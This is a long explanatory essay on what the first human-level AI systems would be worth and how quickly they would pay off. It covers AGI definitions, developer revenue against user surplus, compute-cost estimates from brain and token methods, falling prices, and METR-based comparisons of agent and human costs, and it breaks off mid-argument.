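# What the first human-level AI systems would be worth, and how soon they would pay

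## What is being valued, and what "immediately" means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Companies have invested heavily in building one. The economic case is that labour earns about half of the world's income, so a machine that could do the same work ought to earn a great deal too. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon it would do so.

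Some people expect human-level AI to pay off quickly, as a capable new employee does. The employee reads the manuals, asks colleagues how things work and becomes useful within weeks or months, and a system that could really do the job could fill the same role. Others expect a longer wait because, they argue, every major technology has taken decades to pay off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, estimates that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first used electricity.

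Some of this disagreement is a real dispute about how economies work, but much of it comes from people valuing different systems, counting different people's gains, and measuring time from different dates.

### Which system

Neither of the two original descriptions of AGI mentions money. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001, for a book that emphasized a system's ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was made.

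OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the company's contract with Microsoft went further. According to a press report of December 2024, the two companies would recognise AGI only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This makes AGI valuable by definition, since a system that couldn't make the money wouldn't count. In October 2025 the companies made an expert panel responsible for verifying any declaration of AGI, and the clause seems to have ended in April 2026.

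A very strong definition can have a similar effect. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham counts a system as AGI only if it can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then treats AGI as extra labour, which in standard economic models has enormous effects almost at once. Some economists object that bottleneck tasks would limit total output however cheap the other tasks became. Cunningham answers that if a bottleneck remains, AGI has not arrived. That's fair on his definition, but it shifts the disagreement to when AGI arrives. If thirty years pass between an AI that does most of an accountant's work and one that does all of it, a sceptic will call that slow adoption of AGI, while Cunningham will say AGI didn't exist until the end of that period.

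The choice of target can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Estimating value requires a narrower definition than any of these. An early human-level system is the first deployed AI of roughly human ability, before anyone has made it much cheaper or much better. Its value is hard to estimate because buyers might not pay the first version's price for human-level work, though they would surely pay a few cents an hour. This definition still leaves several questions open, and the estimate depends on each of them.

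One question is whether the system has a body. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, sets a higher bar, taking AGI to make all economically valuable work feasible using computers, though not necessarily cheap. A developer can sell a system for remote work over existing internet connections on the first day, whereas someone has to manufacture robots. So a remote-only system is more likely to pay quickly but has a smaller market. How much smaller is disputed. Firms can already hire cheap online labour abroad, yet such outsourcing is only a small share of the economy, which might suggest that even free online labour would change little. Cunningham, who used to make this argument, now thinks the share is small because of the quality of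 the labour on offer, since plenty of people do very well-paid jobs over the internet. That seems right for programming, but less obviously so for jobs in which remote workers lack trust or access rather than skill.

"Human-level" also doesn't specify which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. Employers have a cruder measure in wages. The 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* observes that most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour. An employer using a system that costs $50 an hour to run would therefore lose money by replacing a clerk who earns $25 an hour, but save money by replacing a lawyer who earns $200.

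Burnell and colleagues propose to score systems on ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system might beat the sample's median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Beating the median on all ten wouldn't make a system as good at accounting as the average accountant, who, unlike the average adult, has been selected and trained for the job. Burnell and colleagues warn that their tests are no substitute for trying the system in the actual workflow.

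A system's value also depends on how well it retains what it learns. An employee who forgot each evening what she had learned that day would be worth far less than her intelligence suggested, because someone would have to brief her every morning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, scores GPT-4 at 27% of it and GPT-5 at 57%, and identifies long-term memory storage as a critical deficit. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. An apparent weakness in a model can therefore come partly from the software around it, and customers buy the whole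 product. However, preserving reasoning during a test falls far short of learning a trade over six months.

Finally, a laboratory demonstration earns nothing. *When We Forecast AGI* treats a human-level system as a laboratory curiosity if it costs $1,000 an hour and as profoundly transformative if it costs $1 an hour. The essay assumes that computing power per dollar grows by about 27% a year and that algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. Together those rates cut costs about tenfold every two years, so the hourly cost would fall from $1,000 to $1 in six years. The rates date from 2023 and may not hold, but a person can consistently expect AGI in a given year and most of its value much later. Developers also hold systems back. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question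 about the mathematics of fluids, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, the one it had released.

The two camps disagree most clearly about a system on general sale that has no robot body and does computer-based work about as well as a competent employee in the same job. Whether the system can learn on the job is best left open, because the answer may settle their disagreement.

After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither defined the term, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that people have conflated how many kinds of thing a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but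 can do little else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. An employer needs a system with enough breadth and skill to do a particular job. If Astra meets that standard, the wait for returns has already begun and sales figures can test the optimists' predictions, but if it doesn't, the value of an early human-level system is still a forecast.

### Four measures of value

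Suppose an insurer handles a million routine claims a year and spends $100 in staff time on each. A developer offers a system that handles them equally well for $20 each, and running it costs the developer $12 a claim.

| Measure | Per year | Calculation, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $20 million | the price, $20 |
| Developer's profit | $8 million | $20 price less $12 running cost |
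| Benefit to users | $80 million | $100 old cost less $20 price |
| Addition to GDP | $88 million | $100 of labour freed for other work, less $12 of resources used |

The insurer gains ten times what the developer makes. Competition can widen the gap: if a rival forces the price down to $13, the developer's profit falls to $1 million and the insurer's benefit rises to $87 million, while the total stays the same. The developer's original $8 million profit also excludes the cost of building the system. A developer that had spent $40 million building it would need five years to earn that back, while the insurer would be ahead from the first month.

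The last row needs the most care. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and the $88 million adds to GDP only if the former claims staff find other work worth as much as their old work. While they are unemployed, the country handles the same claims and produces nothing extra. GDP gains can therefore lag far behind revenue even when the technology works perfectly.

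Profit can also come later than revenue. OpenAI was running at a loss when the press reported its $100 billion clause, and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

Real figures show a gap about as wide as the invented ones. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user in March 2026 would want $124.50. For 115 million users over twelve months, that comes to about $172 billion of consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. They compared this with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14 billion, a twelfth as much.

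The comparison is rough because it omits sales to businesses and takes its revenue figure from a forecast for 2025 by the research firm Gartner. Much of the surplus also comes from a minority of enthusiasts. The median user would have accepted about $11 a month, and valuing everyone at that rate would lower the total to about $16 billion. Surplus exceeding revenue does fit with older work by William Nordhaus, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns to major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the surplus never enters GDP, which counts what people pay. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, has since estimated the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users than in March but a slightly lower average valuation.

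### What would count as immediate

An early human-level system could be very valuable to its users in its first year and still earn its developer nothing. The claim that it would pay "immediately" therefore has to specify who gets paid, how much and by when. One workable version is that, within two years of the first sale, customers spend at least $100 billion a year on the system, beyond what earlier models already brought in. Revenue is a useful measure because it shows up early and companies report it. The $100 billion threshold is a convention, at less than a thousandth of world output, and someone could reasonably halve or double it. The two-year deadline matters more because it is much shorter than the decades electricity took, so it can distinguish between the extreme positions. If a system took six or seven years, though, both sides would claim to have been right.

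If the two years pass and the money hasn't come, what happens next depends heavily on why. The reason may be an adoption lag, the time between when a technology can do a job and when employers widely use it for that job. It could also be a capability gap, something the job requires that the system still cannot do.

People easily confuse slow adoption of a system with the system's inability to do the whole job. Image-recognition software made a famous advance in 2012, but eleven years later it had had little effect on the job market for radiologists. One reason was slow adoption. A practitioner quoted in *When We Forecast AGI* explains that hospitals lock up their data, each works differently, and regulation is strict. But a large part of a radiologist's job is explaining findings to other physicians, which image-classifying software could not do, however quickly hospitals adopted it.

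One way to tell slow adoption from a gap in ability is to imagine the system frozen at its present ability. Use would keep growing if adopters had been slow, but would stall until a better version came out if there was a gap. In practice nobody can run this test, because developers replace their models every few months. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* accepts that slow spread can cause real delay, but argues that uptake can be swift once a technology reaches a certain quality. From outside, closing a gap would look like this too.

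*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a model with a purer case of lag, in which AI "geniuses" suddenly become available and are mainly useful for solving non-routine problems. Firms have arranged most of their work to avoid having to solve such problems, and managers are slow to rearrange it. The geniuses are therefore underused for a while, even though they are already capable enough. Optimists reply that a system able to do a whole job could fill the existing role without any rearranging. Sceptics answer that law, liability and trust would still delay it.

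A hardware shortage, which is different from both a lag and a gap, can also keep revenue down. The system works and customers want it, but there isn't enough hardware to serve them all.

### Compute, inference and tokens

The main cost of running an AI system is compute, the computing hardware and running time it uses. Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the hardware adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside the model, often over months, until the model performs well. The developer pays for this once per model. Inference means running the finished model to do work, and each task adds to its cost. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but each working copy occupies hardware for as long as it works. The number of AI workers at any moment therefore depends on how many chips exist and how much chip time each worker needs.

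Developers usually price inference by the token, a small unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Price lists quote dollars per million tokens, usually with a lower rate for the instructions and documents a model reads than for the output it writes. Current systems also use tokens to reason through a problem, call other software, read the results and try again, so much of what a model writes never reaches the customer as finished work. If a task that takes a person an hour takes a system two million tokens, at an average price of $5 per million, the customer pays $10 whether the system needs an hour or four minutes.

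Getting from there to the value of an early human-level system takes a chain of estimates. It begins with the compute cost of an hour's worth of human work. Failures raise that to a cost per accepted result, meaning a piece of work good enough for the buyer to use: the $12 that the insurer's system cost per claim might really be two $6 attempts, one of which failed, and checking would add to it. Next comes the price, which need not stay near the human wage once copies multiply, and then the number of copies that the available hardware can run. These combine as follows:

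*annual operating profit = number of copies × accepted results per copy × (price − cost per accepted result)*

What remains is the delay, which determines the year in which those profits begin and whether the developer's money lasts until then.

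## Estimating the compute cost of an hour of human-level work

There are two rough ways to estimate what a human-level system would cost to run before anyone has built one. One is to take the amount of computing that a human brain seems to do and price it on rented chips. The other is to guess how many tokens a language model would need for an hour of human work and multiply by the price of a token. Measured costs of AI agents on real tasks are better evidence, but they exist only for work that current systems can already do. Both estimates leave out the cost of training and, for now, the cost of failed attempts.

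### Starting from the brain

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. If a system must perform a certain number of operations every second to work at human speed, then

*number of chips = operations needed per second ÷ (one chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved)*

*cost per hour = number of chips × hourly rent per chip*

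Suppose the system needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can do about that many at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of the peak. The system then needs 2.5 chips. At a rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, it costs $6.25 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage. A system that needed 10¹⁷ operations per second would require 250 chips and cost $625 an hour, more than almost anyone earns.

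Rents in the autumn of 2026 were a little higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74, the two systems would cost $6.85 and $685 an hour. Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) reports that rents had risen over the year, although The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips towards the end of it. None of this changes the estimate much, because even using the advertised median would raise the cost by less than a third, whereas reasonable estimates of the operations needed differ by a factor of ten thousand.

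That range comes from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of an investigation for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His main method is to count the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. His best guess is that learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling wouldn't add much to this.

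Carlsmith checked the range in other ways, with mixed results. Image-recognition programs do roughly what some small part of the visual cortex does, so he scaled up their computing needs to the whole brain. That gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, though he describes some of the percentages involved as "very made-up". Scaling up from neural-network models of the retina gives higher numbers, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Physics also limits a computer running on the brain's power of about 20 watts to around 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that a system would need more than 10²¹.

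Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, which may be far more than is necessary. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, when a better design might use far fewer. His numbers also assume that somebody has written the right software, which he says may be extremely hard.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a lower figure, with 10¹⁴ operations a second as a very conservative upper bound. He gives 75% odds that one gaming PC with a good graphics card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the low end for synapses and allows only one operation per signal. He argues that even this is too many, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a chip, without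 simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them itself. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this, though he admits that he has no justification for that number.

The most serious objection to Byrnes's figure concerns memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses holds information the system needs, a computer would have to store 10 to 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can. Byrnes first answered that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes of useful information. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes is several times what he assumed the card could hold. Jacob Cannell, an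 AI writer who read a draft, also objected that compressing the brain's memories would take extra computing.

Memory could raise the cost considerably. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a system that needed 10 terabytes would occupy 125 of them and cost about $343 an hour, however little arithmetic it did. Many copies of a model can share one set of chips, as they do in today's commercial services, which would lower the cost per copy. But copies that had each learned different things on the job would have less to share. Cannell points out that chips of the H100's generation can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so 40% of the peak may be optimistic. At 10%, the $6.85 system would cost $27.40 an hour.

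Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were much more pessimistic than Byrnes. When he wrote, their median forecast was that human-level AI would still need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after it was first demonstrated. He suspects they expected few improvements in algorithms, or had in mind an easier test that a huge language model might pass by brute force.

| Operations per second | What the figure represents | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
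|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the synapse-based range | 0.025 | $0.07 |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 0.25 | $0.69 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 2.5 | $6.85 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the synapse-based range | 250 | $685 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median | 750 | $2,055 |
| 10²¹ | Less than 10% chance of needing more | 2.5 million | $6.85 million |

These costs range from a few cents to more than any employer would pay, so the estimation method rules out very little. It does make it plausible that present-day chips, given the right software, could do human-level work for less than a human wage. It is much less informative about an early human-level system, which might use far more computing than a brain's work requires. Byrnes's own estimate is for a system three years after the technique for building it has become widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient.

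### Starting from language models

The second method uses a simpler formula:

*cost per hour = tokens per hour's worth of human work × price per token*

An online exchange from the period when GPT-4 was the leading model shows how sensitive the estimate is to its assumptions. One participant supposed that a human-level successor would have a training budget 300 times GPT-4's, and that the cost of running it would rise by the same factor. GPT-4 cost 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens, so the successor would cost $18 for the same number. The participant then treated the model's output as something like a person's stream of thought, produced at the pace of speech. At 130 words a minute, that is about 10,400 tokens an hour, so the system would cost $187 an hour, or about $200.

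Another participant replied that the running cost would rise much less. Developers usually divide a larger training budget between a bigger model and more training data, and only the size of the model affects the cost of each token. A budget 300 times as large might pay for 20 times the data and a model 15 times the size. The participant estimated the resulting cost at about $15 an hour, though 15 times GPT-4's price is just over $9. With either figure, the assumption about how running costs scale with the training budget determines whether the system costs as much as a lawyer or less than a clerk.

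Speaking pace now seems to give far too low an estimate of the number of tokens, because so much of what current systems write is intermediate work. If an hour of human work takes two million tokens, as in the earlier example, that is nearly 200 times as many as a person would speak in an hour. The token count surely varies a lot between jobs, and prices differ by model. Phillips reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 because of cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so it makes more sense to try several prices than to rely on one.

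| Tokens per hour's worth of work | At $1 per million | At $5 per million | At $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,400 (pace of speech) | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.26 |
| 200,000 | $0.20 | $1 | $5 |
| 2 million | $2 | $10 | $50 |
| 20 million | $20 | $100 | $500 |

To match a clerk who earns $25 an hour, a system that uses two million tokens to do an hour of the clerk's work must cost no more than $12.50 per million tokens. If it uses 20 million, it must cost no more than $1.25 per million. Halving the number of tokens a job takes saves the customer as much as halving the price per token.

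The middle of this table agrees quite well with the middle of the brain-based one. Ten dollars rents an H100 for about 3.6 hours, so if the developer sold tokens at cost, $10 an hour would pay for roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to Carlsmith's central figure. I put little weight on this agreement, because the figure of two million tokens is an assumption and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

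What the customer pays also differs from what the work costs the developer. Phillips argues that AI companies charge less than they spend, and that the gap widened in 2026 as rents rose and token prices fell. An estimate based on token prices may therefore understate the developer's cost, even if it is right for the customer.

### Why the first version may be expensive

Both methods can mislead about the first system to reach human level, because a developer can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer, either to reason at greater length or to produce many answers and pick the best. Better training would achieve the same result at a lower cost per task, but it takes months and a large upfront payment. A developer in a hurry will probably reach a new level of ability by using a lot of inference compute first, and reduce the cost later. The reply in the exchange about GPT-4's successor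 also made this point, and added that relying on extra inference could bring AGI forward while making the first versions several orders of magnitude more expensive to run.

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example. In December 2024 it set a record on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another, then applies it to a new grid. According to the forum post *Will the AGIs be able to run the civilisation?*, o3 solved about 75% of the tasks at $200 per task. The smaller o3-mini, on its lowest setting, solved about 10% at 4 cents per task, so o3 cost 5,000 times as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about $3,000 per task for o3 on a more intensive setting.

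The forum post concluded that AGI would be uneconomic. It argued that o3 was unlikely to manage a task that takes a person more than two hours, so at $200 a task it could only compete with people who earn more than $100 an hour. This combines the cost of a puzzle with the length of a different kind of task. Most of the puzzles take a person minutes, so o3 cost far more per hour of human work on them than the post suggests, and the result doesn't show what two hours of programming would cost. More importantly, a commenter replied that the first model with some ability may be extremely expensive to run, but that the ability need not stay expensive.

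Gundlach and colleagues found that o3 was part of a trend. They looked at the best-performing model at each date on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions; a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even though the price per token generally fell, because the best models used so many more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best available performance costs ten times as much.

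Byrnes considers a stronger version of the worry, in which the first AGIs are so inefficient that they can barely run on the largest computing cluster in the world. He doubts this because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters, where a university group or start-up might find a much better algorithm. But recent records have mostly come from large companies with a lot of hardware. A system that filled a whole cluster would also have very few copies, however much customers would pay for them.

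Electricity probably wouldn't make an inefficient system unaffordable, though renting the chips is a larger expense. A machine that drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour at a low American price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How quickly the price would fall

An employer with a particular job to fill cares less about the price of the best model than about the price of one good enough for the job. Gundlach and colleagues therefore also measured how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and estimated the yearly change in cost among models with equal scores. For the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on the science questions and about 12 on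 the mathematics. They put the overall rate at a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of the fall in price came from competition. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are published by its developer, so companies selling access to one can't charge much more than it costs them to run. Among these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which cuts the cost of a fixed amount of computing by about 30% a year, and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

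Other estimates are higher. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found that token prices at a fixed level of performance might be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. *What if AGI is Free?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who put the fall at about 10-fold a year and gave the example of a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Gundlach and colleagues think Epoch AI's numbers are higher partly because they are based on the price per token, without adjusting for how many more tokens newer models use, and partly because they include the unusually rapid changes of 2023. The lower figures seem a better guide to the cost of finished work. Even so, Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a study of whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, that existing estimates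 of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

The rate at which prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of the lowest by only 1.7. This is encouraging for an early human-level system, which would be at the top of the range when it appeared. It also fits the idea that developers first reach new levels of performance inefficiently and then improve efficiency. If the price of o3's ARC-AGI score fell from $200 by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would be between $2 and $8 in December 2026, and at a factor of 31 a year it would be about 20 cents. These projections use rates from other benchmarks, but at any of these rates the cost that made o3 look uneconomic would fall by at least 96% in two years.

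How long an expensive system takes to become competitive depends on its cost ratio, which is what the system costs to do a task divided by what a human costs to do the same task. A system at ten times the human wage has a cost ratio of 10 and reaches parity when the ratio falls to 1. If its cost falls by the same factor every year,

*years to parity = log(starting cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly factor)*

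| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Basis for the rate | From 10 times the wage | From 100 times the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Cheaper hardware alone | 6.5 years | 12.9 years |
| 1.7 | Lowest scores on science questions | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 | Better algorithms alone | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 | Low end of the overall range | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | High end of the overall range | 1 year | 2 years |
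| 31 | Highest scores on science questions | 8 months | 1.3 years |

A large error in the starting cost therefore changes the wait less than one might expect. If the first system cost 100 times the wage instead of the predicted 10, the wait would double. Mistaking a tenfold yearly fall in cost for a threefold one changes the estimated wait by about the same factor.

I think a yearly price fall by a factor of 3 to 10 is the most sensible range for an early human-level system, but the evidence comes mostly from exam questions with short answers. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to paid work, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it among the best-value models. Their central estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, with a margin of error wide enough to include no fall at all. The lower end of the range also looks safer because two causes of past price cuts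 may be missing. Chip rents rose in 2026, so hardware may not keep getting cheaper, and a developer that alone had a human-level system would have no rival forcing it to pass its savings on to customers.

Because wages differ so much, some sales could begin sooner than others. Suppose the first system costs $250 an hour, and its price falls by a factor of 3 a year. It would match the rate of a lawyer who earns $200 an hour in less than three months, since it starts only a quarter above that rate. Matching the wage of a clerk who earns $25 an hour would require a tenfold drop in price, which would take 25 months and just miss the two-year deadline.

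## What AI agents have cost against human workers

AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through many steps on their own, already do some of the work that people do for a living, especially in programming. Researchers can give an agent and a person the same task and compare the costs, so they don't have to guess how many tokens an hour of that work takes. For tasks near the limit of a model's ability, estimates of the agent's cost range from about 3% of the human cost to nearly three times it. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but a lot of it comes from disagreement about which costs to count.

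### How long a task an agent can do

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, records how long skilled people take to do them, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. For example, a model that completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and the model may take ten minutes or several hours.

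Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Not long before, the best models managed tasks of about an hour, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that, according to *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes. Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, though perhaps not for work whose correctness is hard to check.

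METR's time horizon leaves out cost almost entirely. It is meant to measure the best a model can do, so METR lets each model keep using tokens until additional tokens stop improving its performance, and sometimes well beyond that point. An employer would also want to know whether a two-hour task costs $5 or $500.

### Ord's hourly rates

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that in the seven years since GPT-2, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Better algorithms had offset some of the added cost, but it seemed likely that record performance was becoming much more expensive.

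That wouldn't matter if the tasks grew just as quickly. An agent that does tasks three times as long for three times the money has the same cost ratio as before. But if costs grow faster than horizons, each new record is less competitive with human labour than the last. Ord compares this possibility to Formula 1 racing, where the cars show what engineers can achieve at any price and nobody drives one to work. His measure is

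*hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ time horizon*

Ord asked METR for its cost data, but METR warned him that its total spending was a poor guide, since some runs had continued long after the model stopped improving. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the time horizon each model reaches against the budget per task, with both axes logarithmic. A worker with a fixed hourly rate appears on it as a straight line with a slope of 1, because a task ten times as long costs ten times as much. Human engineers roughly follow such a line, at $120 an hour. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten out, because beyond some point extra tokens hardly help.

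For each model, he drew the fixed-rate line that just touches its curve. The point where they touch is the model's "sweet spot", and the line gives the model's lowest hourly rate. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon below the sweet spot and less than doubles it above. The lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, all well below the engineer's $120.

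Near the limits of their ability, though, the models cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour as at their most cost-effective points. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour where its performance curve began to level off. Multiplying the hourly rates by the task lengths gives the budget for each task.

| Worker | Length of task | Cost per hour | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
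| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

GPT-5 looks competitive with human workers at two hours, but most of its budget goes on extending the length of task it can do from 45 minutes to two hours. Those 75 minutes add about $230, or $184 per extra hour. The agent also fails half the time on tasks of these lengths.

Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the edge of AI ability were rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons would come from spending that can't continue, and practical use would fall further and further behind the published trend.

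On his figures, the first delay would be fairly short. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as a human worker at $120. If prices for the same performance fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, the two costs would be equal in six months to a year, before any allowance for failures. He worries that the delay would grow with each new record.

The trend rested on only a handful of models, and Ord judged the relationship from the plots without calculating a correlation. Some models gave no answer until their budget had nearly run out, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. Little of the upward trend remains without o3 and GPT-5, whose prices were estimates based on o1, an older and particularly expensive OpenAI model. Ord thought OpenAI's models seemed oddly costly and suspected that they should be several times cheaper, so he warned readers not to rely heavily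 on the comparison with human wages.

### The case that agents have stayed cheap

In March 2026 the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a reply to Ord that used METR's records of individual runs. His critic looked at each model's successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its time horizon. The critic calculated the cost of each run by multiplying its tokens by the model's price, then divided that by the cost of a person doing the same task. For the leading models of early 2026, the typical ratio was about 3%, which is equivalent to $3.60 an hour for an AI agent compared with $120 an hour for an engineer.

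The ratio also showed no upward trend, even though horizons had grown from minutes to hours. Bills can rise while the ratio stays steady. If one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, the customer pays eight times as much, but an engineer would also charge eight times as much for the longer task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives a reason to expect bigger bills: harder tasks often need more steps, and further training doesn't seem to increase the work done in each step by much. METR's survey of ways to measure agents quotes a similar finding by McFadyen and colleagues (2026), that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks more reliably, rather than by becoming more efficient.

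The critic mainly objects that Ord's method divides a budget needed for long tasks by a shorter time horizon. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few successes on eight-hour tasks can lengthen a model's horizon even if it stays far below eight hours. Suppose that on any task, a model spends $2 for each hour the task would take a person. With a limit of $2 per task, it can finish only short tasks, and its horizon is one hour. Raising the limit to $16 lets it finish some eight-hour tasks, which moves the horizon to two hours. Dividing $16 by two hours gives $8 an hour, although no task cost more than $2 an hour.

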